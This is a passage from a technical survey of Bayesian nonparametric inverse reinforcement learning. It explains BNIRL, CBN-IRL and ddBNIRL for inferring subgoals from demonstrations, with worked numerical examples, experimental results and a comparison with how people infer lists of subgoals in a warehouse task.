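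In the earlier motorway example, the only evidence for two goals was that choices were consistent within each drive. A single action can't show that consistency, but BNIRL can still group actions into clusters because its reward functions are so restricted. A left turn in one street and a right turn in another can be explained by the same goal if both lead towards the same petrol station, and few other states would explain both turns.

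Michini and How also allow a subgoal to be a set of states with the same features. "Any petrol station" could then be one subgoal, rather than a separate subgoal for each station.

BNIRL infers the subgoals and the division of the demonstration together. Some recent work separates the two tasks. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) estimates a reward function for each segment of a demonstration, but relies on another method for the segmentation, such as one that detects abrupt changes in a time series.

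### The two Gibbs updates

Each round of the sampler updates the subgoal of every cluster and the cluster of every pair. A pair's new cluster comes from the direct Gibbs step described earlier, with these weights:

- nₖ × P(aᵢ | sᵢ, gₖ) for an existing cluster k that holds nₖ other pairs
- α × P(aᵢ | sᵢ, g) for a new cluster, where g is a fresh draw from P(g)

On a road that leads to both the petrol station and the customer, the van's actions are equally probable under either subgoal, so only the cluster sizes determine which subgoal is more probable.

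To update a cluster's subgoal, the sampler draws from

P(gₖ = g | everything else) ∝ P(g) × ∏ᵢ P(aᵢ | sᵢ, g)

with the product again over the pairs in the cluster. Michini and How's paper prints a sum of likelihoods here, but the actions are independent given the subgoal, so their probabilities multiply. Šošić and colleagues give the product. The difference matters. Suppose a cluster has three actions. One candidate subgoal gives each of them probability 0.5, and another gives them 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01. The product favours the first candidate by about 15 to 1, because the second makes one of the actions very unlikely. The sum would favour the second.

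### Limiting subgoals to visited states

The sampler must solve a decision problem for each candidate subgoal it compares. If any state could be a subgoal, a grid of 400 states would require 400 solutions. Michini and How therefore restrict P(g) to states that appear in the demonstrations. This assumes that the demonstrator eventually reaches every subgoal, though not necessarily by the best route.

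The program can then solve one decision problem per visited state before sampling starts and look up the stored results during sampling. DPM-BIRL cannot do this, because its reward weights are continuous and every proposal is a new reward function. A finite list of candidate subgoals also makes it easy to average over the prior when considering a new cluster, which was the hard part of Gibbs sampling for general reward functions. This average is a short sum over stored values, although Michini and How use a single random draw instead.

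Because BNIRL considers only visited states as subgoals, it cannot find a goal that the demonstrator never reached. If the recording stops while the van is on its way to the airport, the airport is not a candidate, and the best available subgoal may be the last junction before the recording ended. The restriction can also inflate the number of subgoals. Šošić and colleagues give the example of two trajectories that approach the same goal from different directions but stop short of it. A model limited to visited states needs a separate subgoal for each trajectory, whereas an unrestricted one can explain both with the shared goal.

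BNIRL is therefore "unbounded" only in the number of clusters it can open. It cannot find more distinct subgoals than there are visited states. Two clusters can also have the same state as their subgoal, which would have zero probability if G0 were continuous, so counting clusters may overstate the number of subgoals.

Šošić and colleagues found that if every state is allowed as a subgoal, the softmax likelihood gives too much probability to states at the edges and corners of a grid. An agent there keeps bumping into the wall and staying where it is, so it repeatedly collects any reward placed there. The likelihood also favours subgoals near the end of a trajectory, because discounting shrinks the value of distant ones.

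### Three tests on a grid

Michini and How tested BNIRL on a 20 × 20 grid with walls. The agent could move in eight directions or stay put, and a move went in the chosen direction with probability 0.7. The demonstrator always acted optimally. They measured error as the number of recorded actions that differed from the learned policy, averaged over 25 runs.

In the first test, the demonstrator visited three subgoals in sequence. The error reached its minimum after about 40 iterations, and after 100 the most probable subgoals were the three correct states. Some assignments had still not settled, because the actions fitted more than one subgoal. More iterations would not necessarily settle them, since the data may not be enough to determine which subgoal the demonstrator had in mind.

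In the second test, the demonstrator did not pursue a sequence of subgoals, as BNIRL assumes. It had one reward function, a randomly weighted sum of distances to six landmarks, and produced five demonstrations of 15 actions each. Michini and How compared BNIRL with three methods that assume a single reward function: Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, maximum-margin planning, and the Bayesian method of Ramachandran and Amir. BNIRL reached the same minimum error as the others. This shows that the method is robust, but also that a good fit is weak evidence that the demonstrator had the subgoals BNIRL infers.

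In the third test, the demonstrator went round a loop of four subgoals and ended where it had started. The three single-reward methods never settled on a good policy. A reward that depends only on the current state gives an agent no reason to keep going round. If one state on the loop is worth more than the rest, the agent does better to stay there, and if all states are worth the same, every action is equally good. A single reward function could produce the loop only if the state also recorded which subgoals the agent had already reached. BNIRL found all four subgoals and performed almost exactly as well as before.

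All three tests measure error on the same actions used for learning. This favors BNIRL, which can assign a separate subgoal to actions that the other subgoals explain poorly. Predicting an action somewhere new is harder because the method must first infer which subgoal applies there. Šošić and colleagues object that an exchangeable prior ignores place and time in that inference.

### Run time

BNIRL does most of its computation before the first iteration, while the other methods solve a new decision problem in every iteration. Michini's thesis, *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration* (2013), gives the number of iterations each method needed in the second test. A method's total running time is its setup time plus the number of iterations times the time per iteration.

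| Method | Start (s) | Per iteration (s) | Iterations | Total (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BNIRL | 15.3 | 0.21 | 10 | 17.4 |
| Feature matching | 0.42 | 1.65 | 10 | 16.9 |
| Maximum-margin planning | 0.41 | 1.16 | 20 | 23.6 |
| Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | 0.56 | 3.27 | 105 | 344 |

BNIRL's iterations are five to sixteen times faster than the other methods', but initialization takes 88% of its total time, and it is slightly slower overall than feature matching. If both methods needed the same number of iterations, BNIRL would take less total time from the eleventh iteration onwards.

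These figures are weak evidence about which method is faster in general, because Michini chose the example so that BNIRL and feature matching would take about the same time, and did not optimise the code. BNIRL is faster when the demonstrations are short and contain many subgoals. It is slower when there is a lot of data and only one goal, because each newly visited state adds another decision problem.

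### What the convergence theorem proves

Michini and How prove that, if the model generated the data, the sampler's most frequent sample minimises the expected loss as the number of iterations goes to infinity. The loss is 0 if the estimated grouping and subgoals are exactly right and 1 otherwise. The 2012 paper swaps these two values by mistake, and Michini's thesis corrects them.

The proof has two parts. First, the estimate with the lowest expected loss is the posterior mode, the most probable combination of grouping and subgoals. Second, every update gives every option a non-zero probability, so the sampler can reach any combination and, in the long run, visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. The most frequent sample therefore converges to the mode.

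The theorem assumes that the model is true, including that every subgoal is one of the visited states, so it cannot show that a driver has subgoals or that each is a single place. It also gives no rate of convergence.

Even when the model is correct, the mode can be a poor guess. Suppose the subgoals are certain, but 20 actions on shared roads each have a 60% chance, independently, of belonging to their most likely subgoal. The probability that the mode assigns all 20 correctly is 0.6^20, or about 1 in 27,000. The mode minimizes the expected loss, but that loss is still over 0.9999. For such data, the probability that each action belongs to each subgoal is more useful to report than the single best grouping.

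### Scaling up

Solving one decision problem per visited state is manageable on a small grid, but each solution covers the whole state space. *Scalable reward learning from demonstration* (Michini, Cutler and How, 2013) modifies BNIRL to avoid computing full optimal value functions. Michini's thesis describes two such methods.

The first, real-time dynamic programming, computes values only for states relevant to the demonstration. It starts with the visited states and their neighbours and finds the best actions within that set. It then simulates an agent that follows those actions, adds any new states the agent reaches, and repeats until no new ones appear.

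Michini tested this approximation on grids of 100 to 1,000,000 states. On small grids, the extra simulations made it slower than an exact solution. Beyond about 1,000 states, it was roughly ten times faster, with only slightly higher error. On the largest grid, the exact methods would have taken weeks. Feature matching also benefited from the approximation. But BNIRL's candidate subgoals are all known in advance, so they can be evaluated in parallel. Spreading the work over 25 processor cores made BNIRL considerably faster again.

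The second method removes the decision problem altogether. Michini compares the recorded action with the action that a simple controller would choose if it were steering towards the subgoal:

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(−β × distance between a and the controller's action)

This makes BNIRL usable when states are continuous. A quadrotor is a small helicopter with four rotors, and even a simplified one that moves only in a vertical plane has six state variables. Dividing a one-metre square into centimetre steps, with similarly modest steps for angle and speed, would produce more than ten billion states.

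Michini applied the method to 1,000 recorded positions and velocities of pedestrians crossing a university atrium, with a controller that heads straight for the subgoal. Most of the pedestrians were going to one of four places. BNIRL found those four and a fifth, which Michini attributes to noise in the velocity data. In another test, a person carried a switched-off quadrotor along a path by hand while cameras tracked it. BNIRL found four subgoals at the corners of the path, and a second quadrotor flew between them autonomously. When the person moved at random between the corners of a square, BNIRL again found the four corners. For a flip, it found one subgoal at the bottom and one at the top, where the quadrotor was upside down. Sampling took about three seconds.

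The speed comes from a stronger assumption about the demonstrator. A controller that heads straight for the subgoal ignores walls. If a pedestrian walks around a wall to reach a door, the model may put an extra subgoal at the corner of the wall, although the pedestrian was not trying to reach the corner.

The number of subgoals also depends on β. When β is low, the model can attribute almost any deviation to a mistake. Raising it makes the model treat small errors as intentional and add subgoals to explain them. Michini ran a Gaussian-process version of the model, designed for continuous states, on the same demonstration of three kinds of turn with different values of β. It found one subgoal when β was below 10, about three between 10 and 60, and more above 60.

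### Adding constraints to each subgoal

A reward at one state specifies where to go but not how to get there. Someone sliding a clamp along a pipe has to keep it aligned with the pipe the whole way, and BNIRL can only approximate this with a string of closely spaced subgoals. *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2019) extends BNIRL to a model called CBN-IRL, in which each cluster has a subgoal and a set of constraints that apply only while the agent is heading toward that subgoal.

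A constraint keeps one feature, such as the distance from an obstacle, within a tolerance ζ of its average value in the cluster. The model sets the probability of moving into any state that breaks a constraint to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. For example, if an action leads to three states with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the third state breaks a constraint, the first two probabilities become 0.67 and 0.33.

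The sampler draws a cluster's subgoal and constraints together, because the best choice of one depends on the other. Ten possible constraints would give 1,024 combinations for each subgoal. Park and colleagues reduce this number by discarding features that vary too much within any short stretch of the demonstration, then considering only all the remaining constraints or none. They also have to adapt BNIRL's stored values, since a constraint depends on a feature's average, which changes whenever actions move between clusters. Their program solves the decision problem in advance for a range of possible averages and uses the solution for the nearest one.

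In a first test, an agent had to move around a semicircular obstacle at a constant distance. BNIRL and CBN-IRL both found two subgoals, but only CBN-IRL kept the agent at a constant distance. Giving BNIRL more subgoals brought its path closer to the demonstration. Park and colleagues then trained both models on one winding passage and tested them on 1,000 others with different curves. On average, CBN-IRL's paths were closer to the desired path than BNIRL's, whether BNIRL had 2 subgoals or 16.

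In a harder test with the clamp, each method learned from a single demonstration on a straight pipe, then tried to pass the clamp along four pipes, from 100 random starting positions per pipe. A trajectory optimiser turned what each method had learned into a smooth path. The table shows the number of successes.

| Method | Straight | 90° bend | 180° bend | Several bends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
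| Hand-designed reward function | 100 | 100 | 16 | 0 |
| Maximum entropy | 99 | 100 | 39 | 0 |
| BNIRL, 3 subgoals | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BNIRL, 17 subgoals | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CBN-IRL, 2 subgoals | 100 | 100 | 97 | 95 |
| CBN-IRL, 8 subgoals | 100 | 100 | 98 | 98 |

BNIRL's extra subgoals did not help because they described points along a straight pipe, which are of little use on a bent one. The instruction to stay aligned with the pipe applies to both straight and bent pipes. Park and colleagues also ran CBN-IRL on a real robot arm. After learning from simpler simulated versions of two tasks, the arm passed a clamp along a pipe with several bends and inserted a screwdriver into a pegboard.

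The result depends on well-chosen features. Park and colleagues supplied the alignment and distance measurements by hand and set the tolerance ζ by experiment, so the program only had to discover which constraints on those measurements applied. Learning constraints from demonstrations remains an active topic, and *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) cites their model.

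The clamp test also shows how strongly the concentration parameter α can affect the number of subgoals inferred from a single demonstration. Raising α from 0.001 to 10 on the same demonstration increased the number from 3 to 17 in BNIRL and from 2 to 8 in CBN-IRL. CBN-IRL's success rate barely changed, so the test provides little basis for choosing between 2 and 8 subgoals.

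## Subgoals that depend on place and time

BNIRL can divide a recording into subgoals, but it has no good way to predict which subgoal applies somewhere new. Suppose it attributes 60 of the delivery van's 100 recorded actions to the petrol station and 40 to the customer, and we want to predict which way the van will turn at a junction that isn't in the data. BNIRL has no recorded action there to compare with each subgoal, so it can only use the restaurant rule. With α = 1, this rule gives the petrol station a probability of 60/101, or about 0.59, the customer 0.40 and a new subgoal 0.01. These probabilities are the same at every junction in the city, so the petrol station would still get 0.59 if the van were in the northern suburbs and all 40 customer actions had taken place there.

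Šošić and colleagues trace this problem to exchangeability. BNIRL ignores temporal order, which Michini and How had presented as an advantage because the result does not depend on where each demonstration starts. They also proposed choosing actions in new states by averaging over the subgoals. Šošić and colleagues show that the new state, although it appears in the formula, does not affect the subgoal probabilities, which depend only on how often the demonstrator used each subgoal.

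Exchangeability also makes BNIRL sensitive to noise. Suppose the van is driving to the petrol station and swerves right once to avoid a pothole. The swerve has probability 0.1 if the goal is the petrol station and 0.8 if it is the customer. The Gibbs weights are 60 × 0.1 = 6 and 40 × 0.8 = 32, so the sampler attributes the swerve to the customer about 84% of the time, even though every action just before and after it belongs to the petrol station.

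Michini, How and others later added the waypoint method, which puts the subgoals in order after BNIRL has found them. It uses the order in which the demonstrator reached the subgoals and the distance from each state to each subgoal. Because the method runs after BNIRL, it cannot correct BNIRL's grouping. It also needs a measure of distance between states, which is hard to design when states are not physical locations, and it does not work for several trajectories that are not aligned in time.

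The 2018 model by Šošić and colleagues, ddBNIRL, builds place or time into the prior itself. The "dd" stands for "distance-dependent".

### Linking items to each other

The new prior comes from Blei and Frazier (2009), in *Distance Dependent Chinese Restaurant Processes*. In the ordinary restaurant process, each customer chooses a table. In the distance-dependent version, each customer chooses another customer to sit with, or chooses nobody:

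P(item i links to item j) ∝ f(dᵢⱼ) if j ≠ i, and α if j = i

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between items i and j, and f is a decay function, which never increases with distance. It might fall exponentially, or equal 1 up to some distance and 0 beyond it. A cluster is a set of items connected by links, directly or through other items.

Suppose we record five actions by the van, at minutes 0, 1, 2, 10 and 11. Let f(d) = exp(−d/2) and α = 1. The third action links to itself with probability 0.50, to the second with probability 0.30 and to the first with probability 0.18. The probability that it links to either of the last two actions, which are eight and nine minutes away, is less than 0.02.

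In one possible draw, action 1 links to action 2, action 2 links to action 3, and action 3 links to itself. Actions 4 and 5 link to each other, which the process allows. The clusters are then {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}. Actions 1 and 3 share a cluster without a direct link, so a cluster can cover a long stretch of driving even if each link is short.

The ordinary restaurant process is the special case in which items can link only to earlier items and f equals 1 at every distance, so the chance of joining a cluster is proportional to its size.

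A decaying f also changes the prior expected number of clusters. Suppose the van records one action per minute and links go only backwards in time, with the same f and α as above. Only the last few actions have much weight, however long the recording, so the probability that a new action starts a cluster settles at about 0.39. The expected number of clusters is about 40 after 100 actions and 395 after 1,000, compared with 5.2 and 7.5 for the ordinary process. A smaller α lowers the rate, but the number still grows in proportion to the length of the recording, rather than to its logarithm as in the ordinary process. This is reasonable for a van that keeps getting new errands, but less so for one that alternates between the same two stops all day.

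### Sampling the links

The Gibbs sampler removes one link at a time and redraws it. Removing a link can split a cluster, and the new link can merge two. The possible new links from item i have these weights:

- α for a link to itself
- f(dᵢⱼ) for a link to an item j already in the same cluster
- f(dᵢⱼ) × L(both clusters together) / [L(first cluster) × L(second cluster)] for a link that merges two clusters

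L is the probability of a cluster's actions, averaged over all candidate subgoals. ddBNIRL computes this average exactly, so the sampler never has to store a subgoal for each cluster. The probable subgoals can be computed afterwards from any grouping.

In the five-action example, suppose the sampler removes the link from action 2 to action 3. Action 1 still points to action 2, so the clusters are {1, 2}, {3} and {4, 5}. There are four equally likely candidate subgoals. Each of the first three actions has probability 0.8 if the van is heading for the petrol station and 0.1 under any other candidate. Each of the last two has probability 0.8 if the van is heading for the customer and 0.1 under any other candidate. Merging {1, 2} with {3} multiplies the link's weight by about 2.8, because one subgoal explains all three actions well. Merging {1, 2} with {4, 5} multiplies it by about 0.12. With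 the distances included, actions 1 and 2 rejoin action 3 about 51% of the time, stay apart about 49% of the time, and join the last two actions less than 0.1% of the time.

Actions 1 and 2 moved together in this step, but BNIRL's sampler would have had to move them one at a time. Blei and Frazier found that redrawing links explores the possible groupings faster than the standard sampler, even when the prior is the ordinary restaurant process.

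### A subgoal for each place

Šošić and colleagues define two versions of ddBNIRL. In ddBNIRL-S, the items are states. Every state has a link, including those the demonstrator never visited, and all states in a cluster share a subgoal. If the van has been heading for the customer throughout the northern suburbs, an unvisited junction there will probably link to the visited ones, directly or through its neighbours, and so have the same subgoal.

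The distance from state i to state j is the expected number of steps to reach j from i by the best route. This definition works even when the states have no physical layout, and it allows for one-way connections, because the distance from i to j can differ from the distance from j to i. The model already has to find the best route to each candidate subgoal, so these distances take little extra computation if every state is a candidate. If only visited states are candidates, the program must solve further decision problems to find the distances to the other states.

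A prior that links only nearby states also assumes that the agent approaches each subgoal from one region. A van may approach the same petrol station from the north in the morning and the south in the afternoon. Šošić and colleagues therefore suggest adding a small constant κ to the score:

f(d) = (1 − κ) × (a function that decays to zero) + κ

Distant states can then still link to each other, so the two approaches can share one subgoal.

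Including unvisited states from the start also means that ddBNIRL-S doesn't have to rerun its sampler to add them later. In the ordinary restaurant process, an item with no data doesn't affect how the others group. Blei and Frazier prove that this is generally untrue of the distance-dependent process. In their example, two people are more likely to share preferences if they have a friend in common, even if nobody knows the friend's preferences. Adding an item later can therefore change the existing clusters, so the sampler would have to run again.

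### A subgoal for each moment

In ddBNIRL-T, the items are state-action pairs, as in BNIRL, and the distance between two pairs is the time between their recordings. The prior favours agents that pursue a subgoal for a while before switching to another.

This helps the model handle the swerve around the pothole. Suppose the swerve's links to the actions just before and after it, which belong to the petrol station subgoal, have a total weight of 2, its links to the customer actions later in the day have a total weight of 0.02, and α = 0.1. Suppose also that the swerve has an average probability of 0.3 over all candidate subgoals. Multiplying each weight by the probability of the swerve under that subgoal gives 0.2 (2 × 0.1) for the petrol station, 0.016 (0.02 × 0.8) for the customer and 0.03 (0.1 × 0.3) for a new subgoal, so the swerve stays with the petrol station about 81% of the time. The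 drawback is that the model may miss a real subgoal that lasts only a moment, because the numbers could be the same if the driver had turned right to post a letter.

| | ddBNIRL-S | ddBNIRL-T |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What has a subgoal | each state | each recorded action |
| Distance | expected steps between states | time between recordings |
| Timestamps needed | no | yes |
| Subgoal on a second visit to a state | the same | can differ |

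The choice depends on whether a fixed rule from states to actions can describe the agent's behaviour. Such a rule always exists for a rational agent with a fixed reward function, full knowledge of its surroundings and unchanging dynamics. ddBNIRL-S can represent any such rule, if necessary by giving every state its own subgoal. If the agent returns to a state and takes a different action, ddBNIRL-S has to treat one of the actions as a mistake. BNIRL would allow two subgoals for that state, even if the reward function had never changed.

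ddBNIRL-T is the better choice if the agent's goals change over time, or if its decisions depend on something missing from the state. The van may turn left at a crossroads when its tank is empty and right when it is full. An observer who cannot see the fuel gauge needs ddBNIRL-T. One who can see it could add the fuel level to the state and use ddBNIRL-S instead. Unlike hidden Markov models, neither version has to estimate the probability of moving from each subgoal to each other one.

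### Repairing the softmax likelihood

Šošić and colleagues also replace BNIRL's likelihood. BNIRL assigns an arbitrary reward c for reaching a subgoal, which affects how competent the agent seems. Suppose that with c = 1, turning left has a value of 0.9 for reaching the petrol station and turning right has a value of 0.8. With β = 5, the softmax rule makes a left turn 1.6 times as likely as a right turn. With c = 10, the values are 9 and 8, and a left turn becomes 148 times as likely, although the roads and the best route are the same. The modeller therefore has no obvious basis for choosing β.

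Adding a constant reward in every state does not cause this problem, although Šošić and colleagues suggest that it does. The constant raises the value of every action equally, and the softmax rule depends only on differences between values. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) prove exactly which changes to a reward function leave softmax behaviour the same. These are potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, for any function Φ, and redistributing reward among the possible next states without changing its average. Adding a constant is a case of potential shaping, but multiplying the reward generally changes the behaviour.

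The scale problem also helps explain BNIRL's spurious subgoals at the edges of a grid, because collecting the same reward repeatedly has the same effect as a larger c. Suppose a subgoal in the open is worth 5 to an agent that has reached it and one in the corner is worth 10, and that moving towards either one rather than away from it gains a tenth of its value. With β = 2 and only these two moves available, an agent pursuing the open subgoal moves towards it with probability 0.73, and an agent pursuing the corner subgoal does so with probability 0.88. Five moves that lead equally well towards both subgoals are then about 2.5 times as likely under the corner subgoal.

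The replacement rescales the values in each state so that the best action scores 1 and the worst scores 0:

Q̃(s, a | g) = [Q(s, a | g) − min Q(s, b | g)] / [max Q(s, b | g) − min Q(s, b | g)]

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β Q̃(s, a | g))

The minimum and maximum are over all actions b available in s. If all the actions are equally good, they are equally likely. Otherwise, the best action is exp(β) times as likely as the worst, which gives β a fixed meaning. For example, the best action is about 100 times as likely as the worst when β = 4.6. Multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change Q̃.

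In the corner example, the five moves are now as likely under one subgoal as under the other. Rescaling also reduces the effect of discounting, which had favoured subgoals near the end of a recording. In a test on a grid with walls, the new likelihood gave high probability to every state in three corridors beyond the end of the path, because a subgoal anywhere in those corridors would explain the path equally well. If unvisited states are allowed as candidates, the model can therefore consider the airport even if the recording ends before the van arrives.

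But rescaling discards information about how much a choice matters. A choice that makes almost no difference gets the same range of scores as a crucial one, so the model predicts equal care in both. The scores also depend on the worst action available. If three actions have values 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, and β = 4.6, the best is 10 times as likely as the second best. Adding a fourth action with value 0, such as driving into a river, reduces that ratio to 1.6, so the model predicts less careful choices among the original three.

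### Experiments with ddBNIRL

Šošić and colleagues first ran both versions on Michini and How's grid with three subgoals. The groupings were smoother than BNIRL's, and the model returned a probability for each possible subgoal location. Where the path went round the right-hand end of a wall, the model spread the probability over a large area behind the wall, because a subgoal anywhere in that area would explain the detour.

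They then tested prediction on randomly generated problems with 100 states and 10 actions. In each problem, some randomly chosen states had rewards between 0 and 1, and the rest had none. The demonstrator took the best action 90% of the time and a random worse one otherwise. The algorithms received only 10-step sequences of states, so BNIRL and ddBNIRL also had to infer the actions. They measured how much value the learned policy lost compared with the optimal one, averaged over 100 runs.

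The comparison included three ways of using location:

- BNIRL ignored it when predicting the subgoal.
- An extended BNIRL found the subgoals as usual, then gave each state the subgoal of the nearest recorded action.
- ddBNIRL-S used it while finding the subgoals.

When few states had rewards, ddBNIRL-S and both versions of BNIRL did much better than maximum-margin and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on small amounts of data. As more states had rewards, both BNIRL versions became much worse, but ddBNIRL-S still outperformed every other method, including one that learned a policy without inferring any rewards. In that case, using location during inference worked better than adding it afterward.

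The demonstrator in these problems had a single reward function, often spread over many states, and no sequence of subgoals. Good predictions therefore do not show that the model recovers an agent's real subgoals, as was also the case in BNIRL's second grid test.

In the robot experiments, a person guided a KUKA robot arm by hand. The researchers recorded the position of the arm's end in a horizontal plane and downsampled the data to five positions per second. They divided the plane into squares and treated each movement as a step in one of eight directions. For a cyclic task with 432 squares, ddBNIRL-S learned a smooth policy from four demonstrations. Its uncertainty was high in the middle of the loop, where the arm had never been.

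ddBNIRL-T was tested on eight data sets, including a flower-shaped movement with overlapping strokes. Each recording was divided into segments by hand, and the end of each segment was taken as the true subgoal. The error was the distance between the true and inferred subgoals at each moment. The median error was usually about the width of one square (1 cm), and on average it was more than 70% lower than BNIRL's.

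That is a large improvement, but the test suits ddBNIRL-T because the hand-made labels consist of unbroken segments, which its prior favors. The median also hides errors around the switches between subgoals, where Šošić and colleagues say their own labels are somewhat subjective. Because ddBNIRL-T changes both the prior and the likelihood, the comparison does not separate their effects.

In a final test over 200 runs on the random problems, ddBNIRL learned faster when it could request demonstrations in the states where its predictions were least certain.

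### Computational cost and continuous spaces

Like BNIRL, ddBNIRL solves one decision problem per candidate subgoal before sampling starts. With a standard method, each iteration of one solution takes a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. The sampling itself is more expensive than in BNIRL. One full round takes on the order of

(candidate subgoals) × (recorded actions) × (clusters) × (links)

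operations. There is one link per state in ddBNIRL-S and one per recorded action in ddBNIRL-T. With 100 candidates, 100 recorded actions, three clusters and 400 states, this comes to about 12 million operations for ddBNIRL-S and 3 million for ddBNIRL-T. A round of BNIRL needs only about 10,000, mostly to update the subgoals. ddBNIRL may need fewer rounds, since it can move many items at once, but long recordings are a problem. If every recorded action adds a new candidate subgoal, doubling the length of the recording makes each round of ddBNIRL-T eight times as expensive, even with the same number of clusters. In the worst case, the number of clusters grows too.

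Both versions need a finite set of states and actions. Šošić and colleagues say the idea of a subgoal extends easily to continuous spaces, but the likelihood does not, because computing it requires the value of every action for every possible subgoal. They expect the approximations that Michini and colleagues developed for BNIRL to work for ddBNIRL too, but leave testing on larger problems to future work.

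*Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (Willibald and Lee, 2025), a more recent paper on robot arms, keeps the ordinary restaurant process but puts the context into the likelihood. BNIRL judges each action by itself, assuming that the agent will take the best route afterwards. Willibald and Lee instead divide the value of the route that the demonstrator took to the candidate subgoal by the value of the best route. This gives a score of 1 for a perfect route and γ^n for one that takes n extra steps. With γ = 0.95, ten extra steps reduce the score to 0.60. Like the normalised likelihood, this ratio does not depend on the size of the reward. Their model also groups actions by measurements such as contact force.

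In a simulated task, a robot approaches a box, pushes it off a table, continues to a turning point and moves back. BNIRL assigned 41.8% of the moments to the correct phase, and the new method assigned 89.3%. BNIRL attributed most of the demonstration to a single subgoal, the demonstration's final state, because many actions before the turning point also looked like reasonable first steps towards that state. However, a model that used only the force and distance measurements, with no subgoals, reached 79.5%, so much of the improvement over BNIRL may come from those measurements.

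## How people infer lists of subgoals

In their robot experiments, Šošić and colleagues decided by hand where one subgoal ended and the next began, and called some of those decisions subjective. Recordings rarely include a statement of what the demonstrator intended. Another way to judge a model is to show people the same behaviour and compare their answers with the model's, as Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum did in *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (2016). Their model groups whole demonstrations, as DPM-BIRL does, but the demonstrations in a cluster share an ordered list of subgoals.

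### The warehouse task

Workers in a simulated warehouse collect items and deliver them to one of three destinations. The warehouse has nine items in three rows of three, and a worker can deliver at most one item from each row. Each job has one destination and one or more item lists, each with one to three items. For every delivery, a scheduler picks one of the job's lists, which the observer does not see. The observer watches several deliveries for the same job and tries to work out how many lists the job has and what is on them.

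Workers may also pick up extra items if this adds no steps to their route. A worker sent for items 2 and 8 might collect item 5 on the way, so an item on the worker's path is not necessarily on the list.

The model assigns paths to clusters by the Chinese restaurant process. Each cluster draws a list from a base distribution G0 that gives every list the same probability. The items on the list are the subgoals, followed by the destination, and a planner generates the path:

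P(path | list) = ∏ₜ P(aₜ | sₜ, next subgoal on the list)

This holds if the path reaches every subgoal in order; otherwise the probability is zero. The moves follow the softmax likelihood with β = 6. Each move subtracts 2 points, and completing the delivery adds 100. The warehouse is small enough for the Gibbs sampler to average over G0 exactly by adding up the results for all possible lists.

### Detours and coincidences

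A detour is strong evidence for a subgoal. A step away from the shortest path adds two moves, one out and one back, which loses 4 points. Under the softmax rule with β = 6, such a step is exp(24), or about 26 billion, times less likely than a step along the shortest path. If a worker detours to item 5, the only plausible explanation is that item 5 is on the list.

An item on a shortest path is weaker evidence, because the worker might have passed it anyway. Suppose a worker sent only for item 2 would pass item 5 by chance one time in three. A path that passes both items is about three times as probable under the list [2, 5] as under [2]. If these are the only two candidates, one such path gives [2, 5] a probability of 75%.

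With eight such paths, the conclusion depends on whether they can share a list. If they all do, the likelihood ratios multiply to 3⁸, or 6,561. With the concentration parameter α = 0.015 that Nakahashi and colleagues use, the probability that any of the paths came from [2] is only about 0.4%, even allowing for several lists. But if the model evaluates each path separately, each has a 25% chance of having come from [2]. The probability that at least one did is then 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%, so the model will probably report an unnecessary second list.

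### Comparing the model with people

In the first experiment, 29 adults recruited online practised the task and then judged 22 jobs. For each job, they saw eight paths and inferred the number of lists and the items on each. Nakahashi and colleagues compared the proportion of participants who chose each list with the probability that the model gave it, and did the same for three alternatives to the model.

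| Model | How it infers lists | Correlation with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dirichlet process | paths can share a list | 0.973 |
| Independent | same planner, but each path has its own list | 0.644 |
| Copy | the list contains every item on the path | 0.495 |
| Logical possibility | scores a list by the share of paths that pass all its items | 0.267 |

People and the Dirichlet-process model both inferred the correct lists in two jobs where the alternative models failed. In the first job, the only list was [5]. All eight paths passed item 5, and each passed other items too, but people and the model could identify the list because the workers kept leaving the shortest path to reach item 5. In the second job, the lists were [1] and [3], and every path was a shortest route to the destination. People and the model found both lists without the help of detours, because the workers passed items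 1 and 3 too often for coincidence.

The correlation of 0.973 mostly measures agreement about which lists were in use. It covers every possible list for every job, and most of those lists are implausible both to people and under the model, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. The alternatives had the same advantage but did much worse. The experiment provides only narrow evidence about how people infer the number of goals, because every job had either one list or two. Nakahashi and colleagues do not separately compare the number of lists people reported with the number the model inferred.

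### A simulated helper

The second experiment was a simulation without human participants. A simulated helper watched earlier deliveries, learned the lists for each destination, and then tried to assist a worker partway through a new delivery. The helper used the worker's path so far to compute the probability that each item in the third row was on the current list. When an item's probability passed a threshold, the helper announced that it would fetch the item, and the worker planned a new route that skipped it.

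Each delivery scored 100 points minus 2 for every move the worker made. Nakahashi and colleagues varied the number of lists per destination, the number of items per list and the number of earlier deliveries the helper had seen. After only a few deliveries, the helper that used the Dirichlet process scored almost as well as one that was given the true lists. Its results also varied less between repetitions than the alternatives' did. But the simulated workers always took an optimal route, so this tests how quickly the model learns when its assumptions about planning are nearly right.

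### How much the prior contributed

The Independent model differs from the full model only in that paths cannot share lists. The gap between 0.644 and 0.973 is therefore good evidence that people pool information across deliveries. But a model with a fixed number of lists can pool information too, so the gap is not evidence that people leave the number of lists open. Nakahashi and colleagues did not test a mixture with K = 2, which could have represented the right answer on every job, or one with K = 8, which could have represented any grouping of eight paths.

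Their prior also strongly favours a small number of lists. With α = 0.015 and eight paths, the expected number of lists is about 1.04, and the probability that all eight paths share one list is 96%. A particular split into two groups of four is about 9,300 times less probable than a single group. The second group also needs its own list. Each list includes one of three items, or none, from each of three rows, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 − 1 = 63 possible lists, excluding the empty one.

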